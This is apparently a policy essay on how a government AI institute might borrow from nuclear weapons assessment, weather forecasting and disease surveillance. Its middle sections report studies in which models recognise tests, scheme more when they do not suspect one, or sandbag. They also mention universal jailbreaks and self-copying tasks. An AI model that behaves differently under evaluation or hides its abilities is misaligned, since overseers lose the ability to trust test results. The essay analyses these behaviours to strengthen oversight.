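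The process begins each year when technicians choose some weapons at random from the stockpile, take them apart and inspect them, then test them in a laboratory or in flight. If they find a defect that might matter, specialists investigate its cause and how many other weapons have it.

Scientists also study the parts and materials in experiments that stop short of a nuclear test. Los Alamos takes X-ray images of mock weapon parts as explosives crush them, and Livermore uses giant lasers to produce extreme temperatures and pressures. Scientists use the results in computer simulations of a whole explosion, which they check against records of the old tests. No simulation is perfect, so the two laboratories use different programs and different descriptions of how plutonium behaves under pressure. They have more confidence in a result when both approaches produce it, and they look for the reason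 when the results differ.

The director of each laboratory then writes a yearly assessment letter. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, early letters were only a few pages long and several were unclassified. The process now takes much more work. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a cycle of about 14 months that produces seven types of report. The three directors and the military commander responsible for targeting the weapons each judge the safety, reliability and performance of every weapon type. They also state whether any problem requires a nuclear test.

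By law, the secretaries of energy and defense must send these reports to the president unaltered, and the president must forward them to Congress. A director's doubts therefore reach the president and Congress in the director's own words. In the 2005 cycle, for example, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether the laboratories' scientific tools were adequate.

An AI institute could fairly easily copy the practice of delivering the report unaltered, but not the yearly timetable. Developers often replace a model in less than 14 months, so a yearly letter would have to cover the risks in general and leave individual models to faster reports. The weapons laboratories also separate urgent reports from routine ones. If a problem urgently required a nuclear test, officials would notify the president and Congress at once instead of waiting for the annual assessment.

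### Review by rivals and outsiders

Each director also gets a report from a red team, a group of experts who challenge the laboratory's conclusions. The law requires every team to include people from both of the other laboratories. GAO found that red teams could interview staff without telling management first, but had no money for their own experiments. The law also provides for separate evaluations, whose teams can see all the underground test data, make their own calculations and run their own experiments.

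How a review is organised affects how well it works. In the 2000s Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design a new warhead, and each criticised the other's design at a large meeting that included government officials. Both designs improved, but the National Academies found that the episode left lasting resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of the agency in charge. Since 2008, a director has been able to ask the other laboratory to assess a weapon and report back privately. No funding depends on the assessment, and some current and former directors say the arrangement succeeds because nobody wins or loses.

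Outside reviewers sometimes catch errors that a laboratory's own staff miss. Sandia's staff missed a mathematical mistake in a safety signal despite in-house reviews. A visitor from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, noticed it. The National Academies also reported a concern that Los Alamos and Livermore were growing too alike as people moved between them and they shared more of their computer programs. If both laboratories use the same program, an error in it could lead them to the same wrong answer.

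### Margins and uncertainties

Los Alamos and Livermore use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to decide whether the evidence about a warhead is good enough. They list the factors most critical to its performance and estimate a margin for each, which is how far the factor is from the point where the weapon would fail to work as designed. They also estimate the uncertainty, which is how far off the margin might be. They can be confident in the warhead only if each margin is larger than its uncertainty, and preferably much larger.

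Suppose that one stage of a device needs at least 100 units of energy from the stage before it, and that scientists expect it to receive 130. The margin is 30. They could be wrong by 12 units about the energy supplied and by 9 about the energy needed. If the two errors are independent,

U = √(12² + 9²) = 15

and M/U = 30/15 = 2, which is comfortable. Now suppose that after some decades the expected energy has fallen to 118 and the uncertainty about it has risen to 16. The margin is 18, U is √(16² + 9²) ≈ 18.4, and M/U is about 0.98. The stage would probably still work, but the laboratory could no longer vouch for it.

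The staff could replace a part to increase the margin M, run experiments to reduce the uncertainty U, retire the weapon, or ask the military to accept a lower requirement. GAO lists replacement, refurbishment, selective retirement and exceptions to requirements among the options officials would consider before a nuclear test.

The answer depends on judgement as well as arithmetic. If the two errors in the first example might have a common cause, a cautious analyst would add them to get 21, which would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.4. A larger weakness is that U includes only the errors someone has thought of, so outside review is important to the method, as a dispute over plutonium showed.

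### The plutonium review of 2006

The core of a warhead contains a plutonium part called a pit. Plutonium is radioactive, so it slowly damages its own crystal structure and fills with tiny helium bubbles. In the early 2000s officials commonly assumed that a pit would last at least 45 to 60 years, and many pits were already more than 20 years old. In 2006 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, proposed a new plutonium centre that would make pits for a redesigned warhead.

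By then the laboratories had evidence that plutonium ages more slowly. They had added a faster-decaying isotope to plutonium, which caused decades of damage in a few years, and compared the results with old pits and past nuclear tests. NNSA asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, to check the work. JASON concluded that most types of pit had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that there were clear ways to deal with the others.

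JASON's review removed much of the urgency from the case for new pits. Congress refused to fund the redesigned warhead for 2008, and NNSA dropped the plutonium centre that year in favour of limited production at Los Alamos. The review was one reason for these decisions, but many members of Congress also wanted a clearer nuclear strategy before paying for new weapons. In 2019, however, JASON urged the government to restart pit production as soon as it could, while continuing to study ageing.

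JASON could change the debate because its members had access to the classified data and no stake in building a factory. It also published an unclassified summary, so members of Congress and the public could use its conclusion. A government AI institute could set up a similar panel at little cost to read the institute's classified results each year and publish what it can.

### Classified tests of AI models

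The United States has started to build something like this model for AI, mostly by connecting existing agencies. In an October 2024 memorandum, the president told the National Security Agency to prepare classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and told the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. A month later, the US AI Safety Institute set up an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce.

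NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's first members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy brought ten of its national laboratories. The members jointly develop tests and assess risks in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. CAISI now leads the taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

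CAISI has also gained access to more models. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that the new agreements cover tests before release. CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Granados Hernández of CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the government has also run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026.

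A classified benchmark has a technical advantage over a public one, because its questions should not leak into training data. But the tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers. One solution is to run the model on the laboratory's own computers. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories to use. The same arrangement could be used for secret tests, although the testers would need to confirm that their copy matched the one on sale.

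Britain also relies on partnerships. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among AISI's partners. For the hardest cyber tests, AISI has security and AI specialists work together to find out how much they can get from a model, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could do. The agenda omits the details of AISI's work on dual-use science, which is research that could be used for peaceful or harmful purposes.

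### A filter for nuclear questions

Anthropic and NNSA have gone beyond testing and built a safeguard together. In 2024, NNSA's experts began probing Anthropic's models to see whether they produced dangerous nuclear information. The two then wanted a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones, but NNSA could not share weapons secrets and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations.

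NNSA solved its half of the problem by writing a list of warning signs that it could release to Anthropic's staff. The signs distinguish questions about making a weapon from those about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, wrote hundreds of artificial prompts to test it, and made corrections after NNSA's experts checked the results.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in these early tests, catching 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagging none of the harmless ones. But even if the test had included 300 harmless prompts, a perfect score on them would be consistent with wrongly flagging up to about 1% of harmless nuclear conversations, which could be a large number for a popular chatbot. In real use the classifier did flag some innocent conversations when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the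 news. Anthropic addressed this by having a second system look at groups of conversations together.

The classifier also missed about one harmful prompt in twenty, and a determined user can try more than once, so it is useful mainly as one layer among several. It does not help with open-weight models, which people can run without it. Still, the project shows that a government can turn secret knowledge into a working safeguard without revealing it.

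### What a margin would mean for an AI model

An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, which a warhead does not. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In every closed-model family, the newest model tested did best. The experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they think about it unprompted or act on it.

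Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) describes safety tests in which models controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and an obviously dangerous task might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Experiments that change the suspicion itself provide stronger evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing company, in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test.

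Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example that fits the weapons laboratories' method well. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer has set a limit of 10% for real use, so the margin is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, the statistical uncertainty is about 1.4 points, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is roughly 3.7 and the model appears safe. But if the model schemes 20 points more often when it does not suspect a test, its rate in real use is 25% and the true margin is minus 15 points.

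More runs of the same test would not help, because they reduce only the statistical error. The tester needs to know how far behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use, and that cannot be worked out from an average score. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both models score 50% on an equal mix of the two settings.

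To state U honestly, an institute would have to estimate the gap itself. It could run the same tasks in an obviously artificial form and in a form as close as possible to ordinary use, then include the difference in U. If all the institute knew in the example was that the gap might be as large as 20 points, M/U would be no more than 5/20, or 0.25, and the institute should not vouch for the model. It could also ask developers to examine a random sample of real conversations, much as the weapons laboratories take warheads at random from the stockpile. Some tasks have no ordinary version, and for those an institute should admit that it cannot state a margin.

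Setting the limit is also a problem, because physics determines how much energy a warhead needs, but people have to choose how much scheming, or how much help with a pathogen, is too much. The method is therefore likely to work best for narrow abilities with a clear point of failure, such as completing a particular stage of a cyber-attack. Even there, a model might hide what it can do, so testers would have to include that possibility in U.

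### Ownership, secrecy and a narrow agenda

The comparison with Los Alamos is weakest on ownership. The US government invented the bomb, and under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 it owned nearly all the material needed to make one and treated weapon designs as secret from the start. Companies worked as its contractors. Private companies own frontier AI models, so a government laboratory has to ask them for access.

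Supporters can reply that a laboratory needs to understand the threat but does not need to own the model. NNSA did not own Anthropic's model when it helped to build the classifier, and CAISI has agreements with five developers. This is a good answer for tests of weapons knowledge, where the government's expertise matters most, but it is less convincing for questions about how models work. Los Alamos understood bombs because it designed them, whereas an institute that trains no frontier models will know less about them than the companies do.

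Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The weapons laboratories addressed this by building checks that work among people with clearances, including a rival laboratory, red teams and JASON. But those checks depended on a second group with similar skill and access to the same data. For AI, the United States and Britain are the obvious pair to check each other's work, since they already share intelligence. The White House's request to hold models back from AISI showed that even this partnership has limits.

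Other countries are in a worse position. Granados Hernández writes that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments. This is understandable, because they cannot check a verdict without seeing the evidence. An institute could reduce the problem by keeping only the dangerous material secret, as Canada's institute recommends.

Another objection is that a security laboratory will study only what security officials worry about. TRAINS's published list covers weapons, cyber-attacks, infrastructure and military uses, but does not mention AI systems that escape their developers' control or AI's influence on people's opinions. Britain's experience suggests that this narrowing is avoidable. AISI's agenda included both subjects after "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name, and its staff study loss of control with methods that the nuclear and aviation industries use to trace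 how a system could fail. According to Gallo, some members of Congress have the opposite complaint about contractor-run centres, that they drift beyond their missions.

Long-term research probably does face pressure, however. Basic research fell from 38% of the federally funded work at these centres in 2007 to 21% in 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. The figures cover everything from astronomy to defence and do not show why the balance changed. But if a security department had to reduce an AI institute's budget, it would find it easier to cut mathematical work on alignment than tests of a model due out next month.

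An institute can get much of the benefit of a weapons laboratory without becoming one. An open standards body already chairs TRAINS, which brings in laboratories with cleared staff for classified work. This leaves classified questions to people who can judge them and the rest of the institute free to publish.

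## The case for a monitoring and forecasting service

A new law or cyber-defence programme can take years to prepare, and by then the models that prompted it are obsolete. So ministers need some idea of where AI is heading, as well as tests of the newest model. Some people conclude that a government AI institute should work like a weather service, which takes the same readings for decades and uses them to make forecasts.

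Companies have little reason to keep such a record, and even less to publish a forecast that makes their own products look dangerous. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued for public monitoring two years before the first AI institute opened. They wanted governments to track research progress, the spread of AI through the economy and the harm it causes. Contractors could do some of the work, but the main data and tools would stay in public hands. If governments did not do this, they expected companies to fund monitoring that served their own commercial interests. Clark, as a co-founder of Anthropic, also had an interest in the matter.

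Their proposal was modest, since governments would study only what an ordinary customer could buy. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and recommends requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, any incidents, and their stocks of hardware. Without such rules, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The paper concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

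Organizations outside government also keep such records. METR and Epoch AI, two non-profit research groups, already publish long-run trends in AI capabilities. But much of their money comes from donors, and they can't count on that support lasting forty years.

### FitzRoy's storm warnings

In October 1859 a storm wrecked the steamship Royal Charter off the Welsh coast, killing 444 people, according to Guinness World Records' *First regular weather forecast*. Robert FitzRoy, who ran the small government office that became the Met Office, used the disaster to argue for a warning system. By December 1860, 13 stations in the British Isles and five in France were telegraphing their weather readings. When FitzRoy saw signs of a storm, his office telegraphed the places at risk, where observers raised a signal to warn ships.

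The storm warnings began in early 1861, according to the Met Office's *Our history*. That August FitzRoy added daily public forecasts, which *The Times* printed. He relied on patterns in the readings and on his experience at sea, because he had no equations for the movement of air and no computer to solve them.

After FitzRoy died in 1865, the Board of Trade set up an inquiry into the office's work. Its best-known member was the scientist Francis Galton, whose weather map *The Times* printed ten years later. Galton's biographer Karl Pearson sided with the inquiry, writing in *Life of Francis Galton* that FitzRoy had "more enthusiasm than science". The Met Office's *Robert FitzRoy* complains that many members had never believed in FitzRoy's methods and that none came from the office. The inquiry reported in 1866, and the last public forecast is dated 28 May that year.

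The storm warnings continued until 7 December, and accounts differ about who ended them. According to the Met Office's history, the inquiry wanted all forecasting to stop. But in a Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Storm Warnings Resolution*, a speaker pointed out that the inquiry's proposed budget of £10,000 a year included £3,000 for telegraphy and storm signals, so the inquiry probably expected some warnings to continue. On this account, the Royal Society, which took over the work, accepted the £10,000 but refused to predict storms, on the grounds that FitzRoy's predictions had no scientific basis.

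Ports and sailors wanted the warnings back. In June 1867, according to Hansard, a minister told the Commons that the Royal Society's committee still declined to send them, but was collecting information that it hoped would help it develop rules for them. The committee offered to post a free daily weather report to any place that wanted one, but a posted report would often have arrived after the storm. A group of MPs lobbied the Board of Trade, and the committee resumed the warnings later that year. Public forecasts did not return until April 1879.

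The Royal Society's complaint was reasonable, because FitzRoy had left no clear rules that other people could check or improve. But sailors could benefit from the warnings even if nobody could explain why they worked.

### When an imperfect warning is worth having

Suppose that a fishing skipper loses £10 by staying in port for a day and an average of £100 if a gale catches the boat at sea. Staying in port costs C = £10 whatever the weather. Sailing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of a gale and L = £100 is the loss. The skipper should stay in port if pL is greater than C, or

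p > C/L

which here means a probability above 10%. Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule.

Over 200 winter days with 10 gales, the weather office might issue warnings on 30 days and catch eight of the gales, so 22 warnings would be false alarms. Without warnings, the skipper knows only that 5% of days have a gale. This is below the threshold, so the boat sails every day and the gales cost 10 × £100 = £1,000. With warnings, the probability of a gale on a warned day is 8/30, or about 27%, so the skipper stays in port on those days. The 30 days in port cost 30 × £10 = £300, and the two missed gales cost 2 × £100 = £200. The total is £500, half the cost without warnings, even though nearly three-quarters of the warnings were false alarms.

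A steamship owner who loses £40 for each day of delay has a threshold of 40%. Obeying the same warnings would cost the owner 30 × £40 + 2 × £100 = £1,400, more than the £1,000 cost of ignoring them. No single warning threshold suits both the skipper and the owner, but a service that publishes the probability lets each of them decide.

The rule doesn't account for the damage false alarms do to a service's reputation. The US government learned about this damage in 1976, when it vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu epidemic that did not occur.

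### How to score a forecast

Meteorologists can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now the standard score, the mean of

(p − o)²

over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a gale scores 0.09 if it comes and 0.49 if it does not.

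The same 200 winter days give these scores:

| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No gale, every day | 10 × 1² / 200 | 0.050 |
| 5% chance, every day | (10 × 0.95² + 190 × 0.05²) / 200 | 0.048 |
| Certain gale on warned days, none on the others | (22 × 1² + 2 × 1²) / 200 | 0.120 |
| 27% on warned days, 1% on the others | (8 × 0.73² + 22 × 0.27² + 2 × 0.99² + 168 × 0.01²) / 200 | 0.039 |

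As flat predictions, the warnings score worse than never warning at all, even though they halved the skipper's losses. The Brier score counts a false alarm and a missed gale as equally bad, but for the skipper a missed gale is far more expensive. With probabilities attached, the same warnings get the best score in the table. (The 27% and 1% come from the days themselves, while a real forecaster would have to state them in advance.)

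The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance of a gale is q but announces p, the score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. Exaggerating a danger to be safe makes the expected score worse, and so does playing it down to please a minister.

### The public archive behind AI weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, publishes a record of past weather called ERA5, which anyone can download free. To make it, the centre's scientists ran one modern forecasting model through the decades since 1940 and kept correcting it with observations made at the time. ERA5 provides hourly estimates of conditions over the whole globe, at points about 30 kilometres apart, including places that had no instruments.

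Google DeepMind used 39 years of this record to train GraphCast, an AI forecasting model published in 2023. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each prediction becomes input for the next, and 40 steps produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip. GraphCast beat the centre's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The centre then developed its own AI model, and in February 2025 began running it daily alongside the physics-based one.

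For a while, Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecast the weather better than the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose data it was trained on. It still could not replace the centre, because each GraphCast forecast starts from an accurate picture of the current atmosphere. The centre produces that picture from satellite, balloon, ship and aircraft observations, most of which governments pay for. Developers also use the centre's records to check their forecasts.

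Old observations can gain uses that nobody planned. FitzRoy wanted his readings to forecast the weather for the next day or two. Researchers have recovered his handwritten weather sheets and can use them to reconstruct storms of the 1860s more accurately, according to the University of Reading's *UK Met Office founder’s 19th century weather data rescued*.

### AISI's record so far

AISI has begun a record of this kind for AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. Staff usually gave a model each task ten times and plotted the best result any model had achieved by a given date.

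| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience | under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5%, late 2023 | over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success on simplified tasks that a model would need to copy itself | under 5%, early 2023 | over 60%, summer 2025 |
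| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who could use a frontier model as for those who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. At an odds ratio of 4.7, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have.

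The jailbreak figures are the most encouraging in the table, but they compare only two models on the best-defended subject. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, so the improvement probably came from the effort some companies put into safeguards.

The report combines results without naming the models and withholds the details of AISI's most dangerous tasks. AISI has good reasons for this, but it leaves a serious gap in the scientific record because outsiders cannot recalculate the trends or add new models to them. AISI could keep a fuller version internally, including everything each model wrote during a test. Its staff have already used such material, running an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of old tests to look for signs of sandbagging. They found no model that openly reasoned about doing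 badly on purpose, though a few noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. Someone with a better monitor could search the same transcripts again in 2035, but running new tests on the old closed models will be possible only if the developers keep them.

AISI says readers should not take its inaugural report as a forecast. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan praised the report for putting "evidence, not speculation" first. But ministers still have to plan for next year's models, and if the people who know the data best will not extrapolate from it, somebody who knows less will.

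### A doubling time that halved

AISI comes closest to forecasting in its work on cyber-attacks. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had reduced the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend implied. The difference matters to anyone planning a year ahead. Starting from 16 minutes, the two estimates give

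16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes

16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes

after 12 months, so someone who relied on the November figure would have expected less than half as much.

AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended too heavily on any one model. When it left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range describes how well the curve fits the models AISI had already tested, and AISI could not have predicted from it that the next two would be so far above the curve. AISI was also running out of difficult tasks. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and the two new models solved nearly all of those, even though AISI limited how much text they could produce.

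AISI then built harder tests, and models soon solved those too. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December both models had solved AISI's hardest simulation in every run they completed. The network in that simulation had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models can do but not what a member of the public could get from them.

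### How much warning the open models give

AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is also a kind of forecast. If an open model will match today's best closed model in six months, defenders have about that long before attackers can run a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test, but they agree well enough to be useful. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI used outside data and found a gap of four months on a general index of benchmarks and up to eight months on METR's measure of task length. In July 2026, it found a gap of four to seven months using its own cyber tests. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated network attacks, it matched one nearly seven months older, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading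 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's separate index and put GLM-5.3, a later model, six to seven months behind.

However, an average lag may not hold after a sudden jump. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before its planned open-weight release, the model performed significantly below the newest closed models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). A lag of four to seven months would put an open model at the level of April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Anyone could have checked that prediction, but AISI chose not to make it, saying that its estimate could not show whether open models would repeat the recent jumps.

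### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI was bolder in private. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes these passages.

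Burnham had the letter published the next day and read its main conclusion to a parliamentary committee. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. His response also had other causes. The Prime Minister's Office says Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter. A cyber-attack that the government suspects was AI-assisted had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions.

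The directors' central sentence is hard to judge as a forecast because it says that something "could" happen and gives no probability or date. Even if people still control AI comfortably in 2030, the sentence will not have been wrong.

The exact probability hardly matters for cheap precautions. The cost C of a Cabinet committee is tiny compared with the loss L from an AI system that nobody can control, so even a very small probability justifies it. Halting the training of larger models for a year would be far more expensive, and whether it is worth doing might depend on whether the probability is 1% or 20%. The word "could" fits both. The cost-loss rule also stops being useful if people set L so high that it justifies every precaution.

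### Whether anyone has scored the forecasts

No government institute seems to have publicly scored its own forecasts of AI progress. AISI's trend reports do not attach probabilities to dated events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. An earlier UK government analysis predicted that the risks of future frontier AI would include today's risks, with potentially larger impact. That is probably true, but it is hard to imagine a result that would prove it false. AISI deserves some credit for publishing both its doubling times and the results that overtook them, which is an informal kind of verification.

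A formal version would take little work. Before each new model arrives, AISI's staff could write down the probability that it will solve each of their tests, then score the forecasts afterwards. Someone who gave GPT-6 Astra a 20% chance of solving the hardest simulation would have scored 0.64 on that forecast, and someone who gave it 70% would have scored 0.09, where lower is better. It would take a few hundred forecasts to show whose judgement to trust. AISI could publish the scores even for secret tests, since the scores reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

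### Forecasting without physical laws

Critics can object that weather forecasters can rely on physics. Air follows known equations that have not changed since FitzRoy's time. AI progress depends on investment, the supply of chips and the ideas of fairly few researchers, and no equation connects these to what a model will be able to do. A curve fitted to past results may fail at any time, as AISI's did within months.

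The Royal Society made a similar objection to the storm warnings in 1866. Forecasters did not use the equations routinely until computers arrived in the 1950s, and by then sailors had relied on warnings for most of a century. A forecaster can work from regularities without a theory, provided that someone keeps checking how often those regularities fail.

AI has a few regularities, such as the scaling laws that Whittlestone and Clark pointed to, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that ten times as much computing reduced a language model's error at predicting text by roughly a tenth. This relationship was very steady, but it can't be used to predict when a model will be able to break into a network. Forecasts of particular abilities therefore need wide ranges. If the cyber time horizon doubles every four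 to eight months, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to between 45 minutes and about two hours in a year. A minister planning cyber-defences could still use that range, because the work would need to start now in either case.

A more difficult problem is that companies, unlike storms, react to forecasts. If an institute predicts that a model will help criminals and the developer adds better safeguards in response, the prediction will look wrong because the developer acted on it. An institute can partly avoid this by forecasting what models will do in tests with the safeguards off, rather than how much real harm they will cause.

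An institute also cannot practise on the events that matter most. Ten gales in a winter soon show whether a weather forecaster is any good, but an institute cannot wait for repeated losses of control over AI to test its forecasts. De Zoete and Burnikell warn about AI that builds its successors, and an institute could predict earlier steps towards that and score its predictions. For example, it could forecast how much of a developer's research AI will do each year. It would need the developers' internal figures, which no law requires them to hand over.

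## The case for a surveillance and response agency

Public health agencies spend much of their time responding to harm that has already happened, whereas tests and forecasts try to anticipate it. Regulators usually approve a new vaccine after trials on thousands of people. Health agencies then collect reports of illness among the millions who receive it, investigate anything unusual and try to stop the cause. Some people think a government AI institute should do the same, because some harms from AI will appear only when many people use it.

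The arithmetic supports them. If a product harms a fraction p of its users, the chance that a trial with n people includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm affects one person in 100,000, a trial of 5,000 people has about a 5% chance of including a case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 people, and a single case would still look like a coincidence. If 40 million people then use the product, about 400 of them are harmed.

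Running a model 300,000 times costs an institute far less than running a trial on 300,000 people, so harms that are merely rare are easier to find in AI. But testers have to guess what people will ask a model, what software they will connect it to and what they will do with the answers. A chatbot that feeds a lonely person's delusions over three months could pass an hour-long test.

### Langmuir's investigators

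Until the 1950s, "surveillance" in medicine meant watching a person who might have caught a disease, according to *Etymologia* (2015), a short history of the word. Alexander Langmuir, who became the CDC's first chief epidemiologist in 1949, promoted the present meaning of following a disease through a whole population so that health officials can act. By this definition, a database of AI incidents is part of surveillance only if someone acts on it.

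Langmuir founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service in 1951, during the Korean War, to give early warning of a biological attack. It recruits doctors, nurses, veterinarians and scientists for two years and trains them mainly by sending them to investigate outbreaks. Schultz and Schaffner (2015), in *Alexander Duncan Langmuir*, count more than 3,500 officers by 2014, many of whom went on to run state health departments. The CDC therefore had former trainees in many of the offices it relied on for reports.

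The CDC began as an obscure agency with little authority over the states, so it needed goodwill. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes how it won money and responsibilities by offering advice, specialist laboratory work and quick help during outbreaks. AISI, which also lacks legal powers, could try the same approach with hospitals, banks and software companies dealing with an AI incident.

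The service established its reputation in 1955, when some children developed polio soon after receiving Jonas Salk's new vaccine. Manufacturers killed the virus in the vaccine with formaldehyde, so it should not have been able to infect anyone. Polio was also still common, so some vaccinated children would have caught it anyway. The surgeon general asked Langmuir to find out how large the problem was.

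Langmuir's staff collected details of each case, including when the child had received the vaccine and which company had made it. The cases were concentrated among children who had received vaccine from one company, Cutter Laboratories. If the timing had been a coincidence, the cases should have been spread across the manufacturers roughly in proportion to the doses each supplied. Paralysis also tended to begin in the injected limb. According to Schultz and Schaffner, the staff identified the source within days, and Langmuir accurately predicted how many more cases would follow, including among people who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

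Cutter's vaccine had passed the compulsory safety tests. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of public attitudes to vaccines, reports that 120,000 children received live virus. About 70,000 of them had mild polio, 200 were left with permanent disabilities and ten died. Health officials could at least withdraw the remaining vials. A developer can likewise change or switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

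### The epidemic that never came

In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Blood tests indicated that it had spread to more than 200 of them. The government's vaccine advisers thought a pandemic was possible, and the CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended enough vaccine for the whole population.

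The government had reason to hurry because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished that year's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. According to Sencer and Millar's *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), restarting production after that would have taken several months. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it, but in March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate everyone, and Congress funded it.

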